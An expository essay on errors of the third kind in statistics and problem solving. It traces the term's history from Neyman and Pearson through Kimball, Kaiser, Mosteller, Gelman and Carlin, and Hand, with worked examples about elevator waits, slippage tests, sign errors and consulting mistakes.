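# Errors of the third kind: solving the wrong problem precisely

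## What an error of the third kind is

An error of the third kind, or Type III error, in its best-known sense is a correct answer to the wrong problem. The name follows on from the Type I and Type II errors of statistical hypothesis testing, and since 1947 different writers have used it for different mistakes. Writers usually illustrate the best-known sense with a story about elevators that Russell Ackoff, an American operations researcher and management theorist, published several times.

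*Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, by the policy scholar William Dunn, adapts a story from a book Ackoff published in 1978. Tenants of an office building complain about the elevators, and some threaten to move out. The manager calls in elevator engineers, who suggest adding elevators, replacing the existing ones with faster ones, or installing a computerised control system to route the cars better. The rents do not justify the cost of any of these options. Then a young assistant in human resources suggests putting full-length mirrors in the elevator lobbies. Once the mirrors are up, people waiting can look at themselves and, discreetly, at each other, and the wait seems short.

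This is a fable, and nobody should take it as evidence. Ackoff labelled it "Fable 3.2" in the 1978 book. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, retells it in a column and admits that nobody now knows who the clever analyst was. The details also vary between tellings, including the important one of whether the wait really was too long. In Ackoff's 1999 wording, reproduced in Benjamin's *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy* (2020), the engineers first establish that the average wait really is too long. In a later telling, Signal v. Noise's *Defining the problem of elevator waiting times* (2008), the man who thinks of the mirrors asks himself why people complain about such a short wait.

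If the wait was short, the engineers were working on a problem that hardly existed, but if it was too long, the mirrors did nothing to shorten it. Dunn treats the mirrors as the correct reading of the problem and everyone else's reading as a Type III error. That judgment suits a manager who wants the complaints to stop and the tenants to stay, but it is less satisfactory for an employee who keeps arriving late for meetings. Dunn's own version mentions that the situation was hurting employees' performance. Which problem was the "right" one depends on whose complaint counts, and Ackoff in effect settles this by ending the story when the complaints end.

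### Type I and Type II errors

The numbering starts with Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who set out the modern theory of hypothesis tests in the 1930s. A null hypothesis is the statement that an analyst tries to reject, usually that some quantity has not changed or that two groups do not differ. The analyst starts by assuming it is true, works out how far the data would stray from it by chance, and rejects it if the data stray further than that.

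Suppose the building in the story does get the control system (the figures here are invented). Before the change, waits averaged 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Afterwards the manager times 100 waits. Their average has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 seconds, so if the system changed nothing, the sample average would fall within about 4 seconds of 60 in 95 cases out of 100. She therefore rejects the null hypothesis, that the true average is still 60 seconds, if her sample average is below about 56 or above about 64.

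A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis. Suppose the system does nothing, but the manager happens to time a batch that averages 55 seconds and announces a change. Her cut-offs hold the risk of this at 5 per cent. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. Suppose the system has brought the true average down to 57 seconds, but her sample averages 58 and she finds no evidence of a change. With 100 waits, she would miss an improvement of that size about two times in three.

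She can trade one risk against the other. If she moves the cut-offs outwards so that the risk of a Type I error falls to 1 per cent, she misses the same improvement about six times in seven. If she keeps the risk of a Type I error at 5 per cent but times 400 waits instead of 100, the risk of missing the improvement drops to about 15 per cent. She can work out these risks before she times any waits if she assumes a size for the improvement.

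### Who gave the name to what

The earliest of the extensions was a joke by F. N. David, who worked at University College London and was for a time a colleague of both Neyman and Pearson. At the end of a technical article, *A Power Function for Tests of Randomness in a Sequence of Alternatives* (David, 1947), she tried to head off the criticism that she was committing an error "of the third kind", by which she meant choosing a test to suit her sample.

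A year later, in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, Mosteller (1948) seriously proposed a third kind of error: correctly rejecting the null hypothesis for the wrong reason. His test is designed to find one population among several that has shifted away from the rest. An analyst who uses it can correctly conclude that the populations differ but misidentify the one that shifted.

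The sense most people now have in mind comes from *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957), which defined the error as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem." Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called this definition simple and almost ludicrous. He was writing about statisticians who advise other scientists, and he attributed the error to poor communication between the two. He set aside the case in which a statistician makes a mistake in solving the wrong problem and happens to solve the right one.

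Henry Kaiser, a psychologist, used the name for yet another error, in which an analyst rejects "no difference" and then gets the direction of the difference wrong. Some reference works date his paper to 1966, but East Carolina University's *Controlling Type III Errors* and *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter* (2017) cite it as 1960, which is the date to use.

In 1968 Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, returned the name to a meaning close to Kimball's when he briefly described the error as solving the wrong problem precisely. Raiffa was writing from memory and credited the idea to the statistician John Tukey, apparently by mistake. He also suggested a fourth kind of error, solving the right problem too late.

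In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) defined the error as the probability of having solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. Ian Mitroff, a management scholar, had already used the phrase in *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper that recommends debate between opposed positions as a way to limit such errors.

Others have proposed errors with higher numbers. In 1970 Marascuilo and Levin proposed a Type IV error for the wrong interpretation of a correctly rejected hypothesis, and in 2009 Mitroff and Abraham Silvers used the same name for the deliberate choice of wrong questions. The East Carolina page lists a Type IX error, in which a client dislikes the result and asks for an unsuitable analysis that might yield a better one, and the consultant insults the client. Type III does not, strictly speaking, have a settled meaning,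 and neither do the higher types.

### Two families of error

The serious proposals fall fairly cleanly into two groups. David, Mosteller and Kaiser were concerned with errors within a test, where the question is fixed and the analyst errs in choosing the test or interpreting its result. Kimball, Raiffa, and Mitroff and Featheringham were concerned with errors in choosing the problem.

This report uses two terms to distinguish the main senses. In a *wrong-direction error*, which is Kaiser's sense, the analyst correctly rejects the hypothesis of no difference but gets the direction of the difference wrong. In a *wrong-problem error*, which is Kimball's and Mitroff's sense, the analyst correctly answers a problem other than the one that needed solving.

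The building manager can make either mistake. Suppose the control system has slightly lengthened the average wait, to 61 seconds, but by chance her 100 timings average 55. She correctly rejects "no change" but reports that the elevators are faster, which is a wrong-direction error. Now suppose the system has cut the average wait to 57 seconds, and she detects this and reports it accurately. If the tenants were complaining because they were bored, and a wait three seconds shorter doesn't change that, she has made a wrong-problem error.

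With 4,000 timings instead of 100, she would have almost no chance of getting the direction of a one-second change wrong or of missing a three-second change. But more timings wouldn't reduce the wrong-problem error, because she can't learn from waiting times alone whether waiting time was the right thing to measure. She might find out by counting complaints or by spending an hour in the lobby talking to tenants, but neither was part of the test she ran.

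Writers from both sides distinguish the two errors in the same way. Dunn calls the formulation of the wrong problem a conceptual error, as opposed to a statistical or mathematical one. The East Carolina page, a teaching note for statistics students, explains Kaiser's error as part of hypothesis testing and puts Kimball's under a separate heading, outside hypothesis testing. It adds, however, that one could argue that the whole practice of null hypothesis testing is an example of Kimball's error. Writers on Kaiser's side still disagree about whether an ordinary two-sided test permits any conclusion about direction. Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) defends the usual practice of drawing one.

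A reader who sees "Type III error" in a paper therefore has to find out which error the writer means. It is probably the wrong-direction error in a paper on statistical power, and almost certainly the wrong-problem error in one on management or public policy.

### Problem situations and formulations

To call a problem the wrong one, a critic needs something to compare it with. Dunn uses the *problem situation*, an idea he takes from the American philosopher John Dewey. A problem situation is the unsettled state of affairs that someone wants changed, before anyone has stated a problem. A *formulation* is one definite statement of the problem, which fixes the goal, the options, the causes considered and the test of success. On this view, which Ackoff shared, people abstract problems from situations by thinking about them, rather than finding them ready-made.

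Dunn's example is the canals of Florida, where residents and business owners worry that the water is rising faster than anyone expected. An analyst could write the height of the water as a linear function of the number of spillways and the level in the holding pools, which would look like a well-behaved regression problem. But the equation leaves out that residents disagree about how much the sea is rising and how pure water must be to count as drinkable, and that some do not want to pay for spillways. Dunn calls this an ill-structured problem, meaning one whose goals, options or test of success are unknown or in dispute, and he doubts that regression will resolve it however well the analyst fits the line.

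The elevator story can be broken down in the same way. The first two formulations below are Ackoff's, slightly expanded. The last, added here, gives the problem as the late employee sees it.

| | The engineers | The young assistant | An employee who loses working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Shorter waits | An end to the complaints | Getting to the desk on time |
| Options | More elevators, faster ones, computer control | Something to do in the lobby | Staggered starting hours, faster elevators |
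| Cause considered | Too little capacity or speed | Boredom | Everyone arriving at once |
| Test of success | Average waiting time | Number of complaints | Minutes lost per day |

All three start from the same crowd in the same lobby. The mirrors pass the assistant's test but do nothing for the other two. Dunn tests whether a formulation is wrong by comparing it with the original problem situation, which works well when everyone in the situation wants the same change. When they want different changes, a critic who says the wrong problem was solved has to say whose situation remains unsettled.

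People also tend to formulate the problems their training has taught them to see. Ackoff's manager hired elevator specialists, who treated her problem as one with the elevators. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes how an industrial engineer looks at a troubled organisation and finds a poor fit between workers and machines or an inefficient flow of materials, while consultants in marketing or information systems bring their own biases to the same situation.

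The line people quote most often about this error comes from John Tukey's *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), which predates most of the literature on the subject: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague ..." The statistician David Hand (2023), rereading the paper, calls the remark famous.

Tukey criticised statisticians for habitually looking for the optimal procedure under assumptions they had chosen for convenience. He accepted optimisation as an exercise, pointing out that calculus students all optimise the surface of a container against its volume and nobody complains that milk bottles are neither spheres nor cylinders. He thought the danger came when people took the optimum too seriously. He quoted George Kimball (not the Kimball who wrote about errors of the third kind) on how often somebody beats a "best" solution by pointing out a variable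 that nobody had suspected, as the assistant did by pointing out boredom.

Tukey's reason for his maxim is less familiar than the maxim itself. He argued that data analysis must settle for approximate answers because the analyst's knowledge of what the problem really is will be approximate at best. He did not assume that the analyst identifies the right question before starting to answer it.

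## Correct rejections with the wrong conclusion

A hypothesis test ends with the analyst either rejecting the null hypothesis or not. Usually she wants to know something more specific, such as which of several groups differs from the rest, or whether a treatment helps or harms. Mosteller and Kaiser were both concerned with errors in moving from the rejection to the more specific conclusion. *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches* (Adams and Hester, 2013) describes Marascuilo and Levin's Type IV error, which also occurs after a correct test, when the analyst follows it with unrelated analyses and explanations.

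### Mosteller's slippage test

Mosteller designed his test for k populations that are identical, except that one may have "slipped" to the right, meaning that it tends to produce larger values than the others. The analyst takes n observations from each population and finds the sample that contains the largest observation. She then counts how many observations in that sample exceed every observation in the other samples, and calls this count r. If r is large enough, she rejects the hypothesis that the populations are identical and concludes that the population behind that sample is the one that slipped.

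Suppose the building manager has three elevators and suspects that one runs slow (the figures are again invented). She times five trips to the top floor in each, so k = 3 and n = 5, and ranks the fifteen times from longest to shortest. If the four longest times are all from elevator C and the fifth longest isn't, r is 4.

To judge whether 4 is a lot, she works out how often it would happen if the elevators were identical. In that case each of the fifteen times is equally likely to be the longest, and the chance that the longest belongs to C is 5/15. If it does, four of the remaining fourteen times belong to C, so the chance that C also has the next longest is 4/14, and after that 3/13. Multiplying these gives a chance of 2.2 per cent that C has the top three. A or B could have taken the top three just as easily, and two elevators can't both do it, so she multiplies by three and gets 6.6 per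 cent. The same reasoning gives the general formula for the chance that the r largest observations all come from one sample:

k · [n(n−1)…(n−r+1)] / [kn(kn−1)…(kn−r+1)]

For r = 4 the formula gives 1.1 per cent. A manager who wants to keep her risk of a Type I error below 5 per cent must therefore wait for an r of 4.

The derivation uses only the ranking of the times, so it holds for any distribution, provided there are no ties. For large samples the formula approaches k^(1−r), Mosteller's approximation. Here that would give 11 and 3.7 per cent, which is too rough to use with five trips per elevator. Mosteller and Tukey (1950), in *Significance Levels for a k-Sample Slippage Test*, extended the exact calculation to samples of unequal size by adding the separate chances for each sample. With samples of 7, 5, 5 and 2, for example, they found a chance of 5.7 per cent for r = 3 and 1.2 per cent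 for r = 4.

Now suppose that C really is slower, but by bad luck the longest times in the manager's sample all come from A. She correctly rejects the hypothesis that the elevators are identical, but sends the mechanic to the wrong one. Mosteller called this an error of the third kind.

She can work out the risk of this if she specifies how slow C is. Suppose each trip in C takes as long as the longer of two ordinary trips. She can then picture twenty ordinary trips, five for A, five for B and ten for C, with C's trips in pairs and only the longer of each pair counted. The longest of the twenty has a 10/20 chance of being C's. If it is, its partner is removed too, leaving eighteen trips, eight of them C's. The chance that C has the top three is 10/20 × 8/18 × 6/16, or 8.3 per cent. The chance that A has them is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or 0.9 per cent, and the chance for B is the same.

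Five trips per elevator are too few. If she rejects at r = 3, she will reject about one time in ten, and in about 17 per cent of those rejections she will blame the wrong elevator. If she waits for r = 4, that share falls to 8 per cent, but she will reject only about one time in forty.

Later statisticians dealt with this mistake by reformulating the problem. Paulson (1952), in *An Optimum Solution to the k-Sample Slippage Problem for the Normal Distribution*, treated it as a choice among several decisions instead of a single test. Truax, in *An Optimum Slippage Test for the Variances*, did the same for populations whose variances may differ, and listed k + 1 decisions: either none has slipped, or the first has, or the second, and so on. His rule names the population with the largest sample variance if that variance, as a fraction of the sum of all the sample variances, exceeds a cut-off.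 This formulation doesn't need an error of the third kind, because naming the wrong population is one of the wrong choices on the list.

### Kaiser's directional decisions

Kaiser's objection concerned a much more common procedure, the ordinary two-sided test of "no difference" against "some difference". Adams and Hester summarise him as saying that such a test allows only Type I and Type II errors. "Some difference" covers both faster and slower, so an analyst who rejects "no difference" and reports that the elevators are faster has drawn a conclusion that was not one of the options she tested.

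Kaiser's alternative was a test with three possible decisions, in which the analyst concludes that the difference is positive, that it is negative, or neither. The third decision adds a third possible error, which is to conclude that the difference lies in the wrong direction. Leventhal (1999), in *Updating the Debate on One- versus Two-Tailed Tests*, complained that methodologists had argued about one-sided and two-sided tests for half a century while hardly mentioning the three-decision version.

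The usual reply is that an ordinary two-sided test already permits a conclusion about direction. Lane, in *Directional Conclusion from Two-Tailed Tests*, points out that a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5 per cent each, and that a one-sided test permits such a conclusion. *That's Not a Two-Sided Test!* accepts the arithmetic but asks researchers who draw directional conclusions to say that they ran two one-sided tests, one with half the two-sided p-value and the other with one minus that half. Replication Index adds that direction is often the thing worth learning, since researchers may already know that an effect is not exactly zero without knowing its direction.

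The disagreement is mainly about which hypotheses the analyst has tested, but it can affect whether a borderline result counts as significant. Lane's two one-sided tests at 2.5 per cent keep the usual cut-offs. An analyst who halves the p-value and still compares it with 5 per cent accepts weaker evidence, so a result with a two-sided p-value of 0.08 becomes significant at a one-sided 0.04. Analysts can accept Kaiser's argument and still report directions, since his own test allows for them, but they should know how often those directions will be wrong.

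That is easy to calculate. Let d be the true effect divided by the standard error of its estimate, and suppose d is positive. The test statistic then follows a normal distribution centred on d with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst rejects if it falls above 1.96 or below −1.96. Writing Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, the two quantities are:

- power, the chance of rejecting at all: Φ(d − 1.96) + Φ(−d − 1.96)
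- the chance of rejecting in the wrong direction: Φ(−d − 1.96)

| True effect, in standard errors (d) | Power | Chance of a wrong-direction error | Wrong-direction errors as a share of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 1 | 17.0% | 0.15% | 1% |

The manager who timed 100 waits was in the middle row, because the true average had risen by one second and her standard error was 2 seconds.

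The table also shows why statisticians disagree so much about whether the error matters. Les Leventhal and Huynh proposed in 1996 that power should count only rejections in the correct direction, according to an East Carolina University teaching note by Karl Wuensch. In the middle row, that would lower power from 7.9 to 7.2 per cent. Wuensch thinks the correction is usually too small to bother with, and he is right for someone planning a study, since the chance of a wrong-direction error never exceeds 2.5 per cent. But someone who reads a significant result in a journal already knows that the analyst rejected the null hypothesis, so the last column applies, and its figure approaches one half when the true effect is tiny.

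Some statisticians go further and treat the wrong-direction error as the only possible false rejection. Serlin and Zumbo, whom Wuensch also summarises, argued in 2001 that in an infinite population the chance of a difference being exactly zero is zero, so nobody can commit a Type I error. To limit the risk of getting the direction wrong to 5 per cent, they would replace the usual 95 per cent confidence interval with a 90 per cent one.

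### Sign and magnitude errors

In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin turn the last column of the table into a way of examining published findings. They imagine repeating a study with the same design. The Type S (sign) error rate is the chance that a statistically significant estimate from the repeat has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, which measures Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. Both calculations need an assumed true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist on taking from outside the study, for instance from a review of earlier research.

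They developed the method using a 2007 claim by Kanazawa that attractive parents have more daughters. Kanazawa used a survey of 2,972 people who had been rated from 1 to 5 for attractiveness and who later had children. Girls made up 56 per cent of the first-born children in the most attractive group and 48 per cent in the other groups. This difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of 3.3 points.

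From the literature on sex ratios, Gelman and Carlin knew that factors such as race, birth order and the parents' age shift the proportion of girls by somewhere between less than 0.3 points and about 2 points. Even famine and poverty shift it by 3 at most. Ratings of attractiveness are also noisy, so they expected any true difference to be well under 1 point. They ran the calculation for three values:

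| Assumed true difference | Share of significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 46% | 77 times |
| 0.3 points | about 40% | 25 times |
| 1.0 point | 19% | 8 times |

With a standard error of 3.3 points, no estimate smaller than about 6.5 points could reach significance. The study could therefore produce only a nonsignificant result or an estimate several times larger than any plausible effect. Gelman and Carlin estimate that a researcher would need at least a million parents to study a true difference of 0.1 points.

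A conventional power calculation would have missed the problem. Using his own estimate of 8 points, Kanazawa would have got a power of about 68 per cent, which looks respectable. Gelman and Carlin overstate their result when they write that any significant finding from this design is very likely to have the wrong direction. On their own figures the chance is always below one half, though a significant result here still gives almost no information about direction.

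How much this matters depends on power. Gelman and Carlin warn of sign errors when power is below 10 per cent and of exaggerated effects when it is below 50 per cent. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) gives similar figures, with about 20 per cent of rejections having the wrong sign at 6 per cent power and a negligible share above about 30 per cent. So a study can have too little power to estimate the size of an effect but enough to identify its direction fairly reliably.

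Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, calls Type S errors conceptually incoherent, arguing that their probabilities merely repeat the Type I error rate of a directional test or the false discovery rate (the share of significant findings that are false). These quantities are similar, but Kanazawa's readers needed the literature on sex ratios, not just the Type I error rate, to know that the estimated sign was nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

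*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends that researchers test against a minimum effect instead of against exactly zero. This is a sensible way to stop people treating trivial differences as important, but it would not have ruled out Kanazawa's 8-point result, which is more than two standard errors above a minimum of 1 point.

Estimates of how often published results have the wrong sign are fairly reassuring. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) puts the chance that the sign is right at at least 90.7 per cent for a result 2.22 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold. The chance rises as results get further from zero. The title of Replication Index's *Are 2% Sign-Errors in Clinical Trials a Statistical Crisis in Science?* (2024) gives an even lower error rate for clinical trials, but this is a critic's blog post, not a primary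 study. Neither figure is much use for a field that habitually looks for tiny effects in small samples, where Gelman and Carlin's calculation is still the better guide.

### Why these errors have a probability

All of these calculations require a list of what might be true. For the three elevators, the list has four entries: none is slow, A is slow, B is slow, or C is slow. For Kaiser's test, it contains every possible value of the difference, whether positive, negative or zero. Once the analyst assumes one entry is true, she can use her model to calculate how the data would vary, and so how often she would pick a different entry by mistake. That error rate depends on which entry she assumes, which is why Gelman and Carlin needed three rows.

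In a wrong-problem error, the real problem is not on the list. Suppose the manager correctly finds that C is slow and has it repaired, but the tenants were complaining out of boredom. Boredom was not on her list, so she had no distribution from which to calculate the chance of this. Adams and Hester conflate the two kinds of error when they quote Mosteller's passage about misidentified populations and then treat it as a description of solving the wrong problem.

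If she had thought of boredom beforehand, she could have added it to her list of possible causes, decided what evidence would point to it, and perhaps guessed how likely it was. Later writers tried to give wrong-problem errors a probability in roughly this way. But a significance test would not have helped her think of boredom.

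## How an exact analysis answers the wrong question

The real problem is sometimes closer to the data than the tenants' boredom was to the manager's timings. In the four cases that Kimball described in 1957, most of them from his own experience as a consultant, a few more minutes of conversation would have uncovered it.

### Four consulting cases

An engineer studying corrosion wanted to estimate the distribution of particle sizes in a material. He was willing to assume the distribution was normal, but his method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7. He showed a busy statistician 19 sizes, from 0.7 to 25.6, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance when the smallest particles are missing. The statistician gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which deals with that question.

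However, the 19 numbers were diameters fixed by the engineer's timetable, not a sample of particles. He had let a suspension settle and measured how the concentration at one level fell over time. The elapsed time determines a diameter, and the concentration gives the percentage of particles larger than that diameter. Only the percentages varied by chance, and he had not shown them to anyone. He needed probit analysis, which fits a normal curve to percentages recorded at fixed points. A careful look at the list would have raised suspicions, because the last ten sizes fall from 1.6 to 0.7 in equal steps of 0.1. The engineer went back to the statistician only because a figure he had calculated lay far outside the range of a table in the reprint.

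The analysis in the neutron case looks impeccable. A geneticist wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. Mutations were known to increase linearly with dose, so he had to compare two slopes. His gamma rays, from radioactive cobalt, were almost pure, but his neutrons came from a cyclotron beam that contained about 7 per cent gamma rays. He therefore reduced every neutron dose by 7 per cent and took the "corrected" data to a newly qualified statistician, who fitted two regression lines and tested the difference between their slopes.

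The geneticist had taken the gamma rays out of the dose, but the mutations they caused were still in his counts. Suppose that both kinds of radiation really have a slope of 2, so that each unit of dose adds two mutations per 10,000 organisms (the figures are invented). A dose of 100 units from the cyclotron contains 93 units of neutrons and 7 of gamma rays, and adds 200 mutations. The statistician attributes all 200 to the 93 units of neutrons and gets a slope of

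200/93 = 2 × (1 + 7/93) ≈ 2.15

More data would only make this false difference more convincing. If the difference between the estimated slopes has a standard error of 0.15, the test will be significant about 17 per cent of the time. With four times as much data it will be significant about 52 per cent of the time, and with sixteen times as much, 98 per cent. The mistake can also hide a real difference, because it always adds 7/93 of the gamma slope to the estimated neutron slope. Neutrons with a true slope of 1.85 would therefore look exactly as harmful as gamma rays.

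Once someone had noticed the mistake, the two experiments were analysed together, using the equations

- gamma experiment: mutations = a + b_g × (gamma dose)
- neutron experiment: mutations = a + b_g × (0.07 × full dose) + b_n × (0.93 × full dose)

The gamma slope b_g appears in both, so the cobalt data help determine how many of the cyclotron's mutations to attribute to gamma rays. Kimball reports only that the estimates and standard errors were somewhat different. In his view, the statistician could have avoided the mistake by asking what the "correction" was.

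In the next case, a researcher had two correlation coefficients and wanted to test whether the underlying correlations were equal. He telephoned a statistician friend, who disliked long calls and quickly recommended the z-transformation, which converts each coefficient into a roughly normal quantity. The usual comparison of two such quantities assumes that they are independent. When the two men later met at a seminar, the statistician learned that the researcher had measured three variables, x, y and z, on the same occasions. The researcher was comparing the correlation of x and z with that of y and z, so the two coefficients were not independent.

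When two correlations share a variable and a sample, their sampling errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose x and y correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with z at 0.5 (invented figures again). In a large sample, the friend's method would then put the standard error of the difference at about twice its true value, and the researcher could miss a difference nearly four true standard errors from zero. The friend admitted the mistake and referred him to a paper by Harold Hotelling that gives a suitable t-test.

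Kimball called his last case an error of omission. A geneticist studying a virus that infects bacteria wanted to know whether two genetic markers occurred independently. He brought a young biometrician the counts of all four types of offspring. He mentioned in passing that he had a second, larger replication, but said it was probably of little use because he had not counted every type. The biometrician ignored the remark and tested the first replication correctly, but the results were inconclusive.

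The geneticist then thought about why he had counted only three types of offspring in the second replication. The remaining type, which resembles the parents, makes up about 90 per cent of the offspring, so counting it is most of the work but provides little information about independence. He went back and asked whether the biometrician could use the three counts. They cannot test independence on their own, because an analyst can adjust the two unknown probabilities, one for each marker, to fit three counts exactly. But they help estimate those probabilities, which makes the test on the first replication more sensitive. The combined analysis satisfied the geneticist that he had no reason to doubt independence. By Kimball's own definition, nobody in this case solved the wrong problem, because the biometrician gave a right answer to the right problem, though not the best one available.

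### Poor communication

Kimball blamed these errors on poor communication, which both the researcher and the statistician can cause. The researcher may think the statistician knows too little about the subject to follow a full explanation, may know a little statistics and feel able to state the question himself, or may not want to take up too much time. The statistician in these cases does not learn enough about the experiment to give good advice. Kimball considered such a statistician just as much at fault as a physician who gives a patient arsenic instead of aspirin.

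Kimball's remedy was for statistics students to learn consulting as trainee teachers learn to teach, by practising under someone experienced. Their degree would require them to work with consulting groups in government and industry. Letting students sit in on a professor's consultations helped a little, but they hardly took part, and some staff found that clients were reluctant to talk in front of them. Kimball admitted that how best to arrange supervised practice was "anybody's guess", and he offered no evidence that it reduces these errors.

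Statisticians were still telling similar stories in December 1993, when the Royal Statistical Society met to discuss a paper by Hand (1994), *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*. Chris Chatfield warned against answering questions over the telephone, where the statistician cannot see the data. John Nelder recalled a doctor who had asked him how to fit a skewed distribution to data truncated at both ends. When Nelder asked why the data were truncated, the doctor said he had left out the abnormal people. Nelder told him to put them back and take logarithms, and the data then followed a normal distribution out to both ends.

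Kimball warned that people hear only about the errors of this kind that someone has corrected, and he assumed that there must be many more. His four cases can't be used to estimate how many, since at least two came to light by chance. One was discovered because a number was too extreme for a printed table, and another because two friends went to the same seminar. The selection also affects what kind of error he could describe. In all four cases a suitable method already existed, and everyone recognised it as suitable once they knew the facts. A client who is unsure what he wants to know is much less likely to come back and report a mistake.

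Hunter (1981), in *The Practice of Statistics*, describes clients of this sort. He asked two investigators who had been working together for some time what their project's objective was, and they discovered that they disagreed. They argued for 45 minutes while he listened, then agreed on an objective, told him he had been very helpful, and left. Until then they had no agreed question to bring to Hunter, so better communication with him would not have been enough.

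### One aim, several questions

Hand thought that vague research aims misdirect a great deal of statistical work. More recently, in the magazine Significance, he explained this with a distinction usually credited to the statistician George Box. The "big approximation" is made in translating the problem someone wants to solve into a statistical one. The "small approximation" is whatever the analyst has to approximate to solve that statistical problem. Hand's reference for the remark is a 2010 paper on black bears in Minnesota, so the wording may not be Box's own. In the neutron case, treating the reduced dose as pure neutrons was part of the big approximation, and the standard errors on the two slopes measured only the uncertainty in the small approximation.

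A doctor who wants to know which of two treatments is better may mean several things by it. Hand takes her to be asking whether a future patient is likely to score higher on treatment A or on treatment B. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and that higher scores are better (the figures are invented):

| Type of patient | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
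| 3 | 0 | 5 |

Two patients in three would do better on A. But in an ordinary trial each patient receives only one treatment, so the analyst has to compare one patient's score on A with a different patient's score on B. Of the nine equally likely pairings, A wins only three (2 against 1, 4 against 1, and 4 against 3). The Wilcoxon test, a standard method based on ranks, in effect checks whether A wins more than half of these pairings, so in a large enough trial it will favour B. So will a comparison of averages, since the average is 2 on A and 3 on B.

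A health service that wants the highest total score should still choose B, because patients of the third type lose so much on A. But a patient who doesn't know her type and wants the treatment more likely to suit her should choose A. No trial of this kind, however large, can show that A is more likely to suit her unless the analyst adds assumptions about how each patient's scores on A and B are related.

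Hand's next example is a trial of two drugs for stomach ulcers, in which 11 patients on each drug dropped out because of side effects. Among those who stayed, 11 of 18 recovered on drug 1 and 13 of 15 on drug 2, or 61 and 87 per cent. If the dropouts are counted as failures, the figures are 11 of 29 and 13 of 26, or 38 and 50 per cent. The first comparison measures how well the drugs work in patients who keep taking them, and the second measures how well they work in everyone who is prescribed them. Drug 2 does better in both. But if nobody had dropped out on drug 1, it would have done better than drug 2 in the second comparison, by 61 per cent to 50, and still worse in the first.

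The third example is a real dispute from 1978 about depression among women in south-east London. The question was whether having an intimate relationship protected women against depression after a severe life event, such as a bereavement. The proportions who became depressed within a year were:

| | Severe event | No severe event | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intimate relationship | 24 of 76 (32%) | 2 of 62 (3%) | 28 points | 9.8 |
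| Intimate relationship | 10 of 88 (11%) | 2 of 193 (1%) | 10 points | 11.0 |

One team concluded from the differences that intimacy changed the effect of a severe event, while another concluded from the ratios that it did not. Both calculated correctly, and both called what they were looking for an "interaction". Someone deciding where support would prevent the most cases should look at the differences, because they reflect the number of cases. The ratios are more useful for asking whether severe events multiply every woman's risk by a similar amount, though these ratios are imprecise. With one more case of depression among the 193 women in the last group, the second ratio would have been 7.3 instead of 11.0.

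When a researcher can't decide between two questions, Hand suggests looking for realistic assumptions under which both have the same answer. If scores are distributed symmetrically, for example, it doesn't matter whether she asks about means or medians. Otherwise she has to choose, preferably before the analysis. Statisticians who ask for an explicit estimand (the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate) now recommend choosing at that stage.

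### Objections to Hand

Most people who discussed the paper agreed the subject was important, and several disliked the word "deconstruction". Their more serious objections were about who should choose the question, and whether anyone needs to choose just one.

Nelder thought Hand was too tolerant of the additive model of the depression data. It can predict negative probabilities, so Nelder considered it wrong, not merely suited to a different question. He wanted statisticians to first find a model that fits, then use it to calculate whatever the researcher wants to know. Hand found the argument against the additive model compelling, but pointed out that the researcher still has to choose between differences and ratios. He was right about this, since anyone can calculate differences from the predictions of a multiplicative model.

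In another of Hand's examples, an English researcher tests two cars of one type, which do 1 and 4 miles per gallon, and two of another type, which both do 2. He prefers the first type because it averages 2.5 miles per gallon. A French researcher converts the same results to gallons per mile and prefers the second type, which averages 0.5 against 0.625. M. C. Jones recommended the geometric mean, which rates the two types equal in either unit. Hand replied that this answers yet another question. A driver who has to cover a fixed distance in each car wants to know how much petrol she will use, and for her the French average is the right one.

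Andrew Ehrenberg objected to the idea that the right question depends on what the investigator wishes to know. Hand had described a trial of radiotherapy with and without 30 days of a sensitising drug beforehand. If the patients without the drug start radiotherapy at once, the trial compares two realistic treatments but mixes the effect of the drug with that of the delay. If they wait 30 days, the trial isolates the effect of the drug but doesn't measure that of the delay. Ehrenberg proposed running all three groups. Hand agreed that this would answer both questions, but he was mainly concerned with researchers who want to answer one of them and choose a design that can't answer it. Ivo Molenaar, another discussant, added that it might be unethical to make patients wait.

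John Tukey agreed with Hand's main point and disagreed almost as strongly with his proposals. He thought it hubris for statisticians to claim that a single answer exists or that they are ready to find it. In his view, they should expect to fit several models and then try to understand why the results differ. Hand had remarked that researchers with data like the depression study's would not normally run both analyses, which Tukey said was deeply regrettable. Hand answered that the number of possible analyses is infinite, so someone has to choose. Still, running two or three obvious alternatives takes little work, and it would have exposed the ambiguity in both the depression data and the fuel figures. It would not have helped the statistician in the neutron case, who could have tried any number of models on the corrected doses without learning what the correction was.

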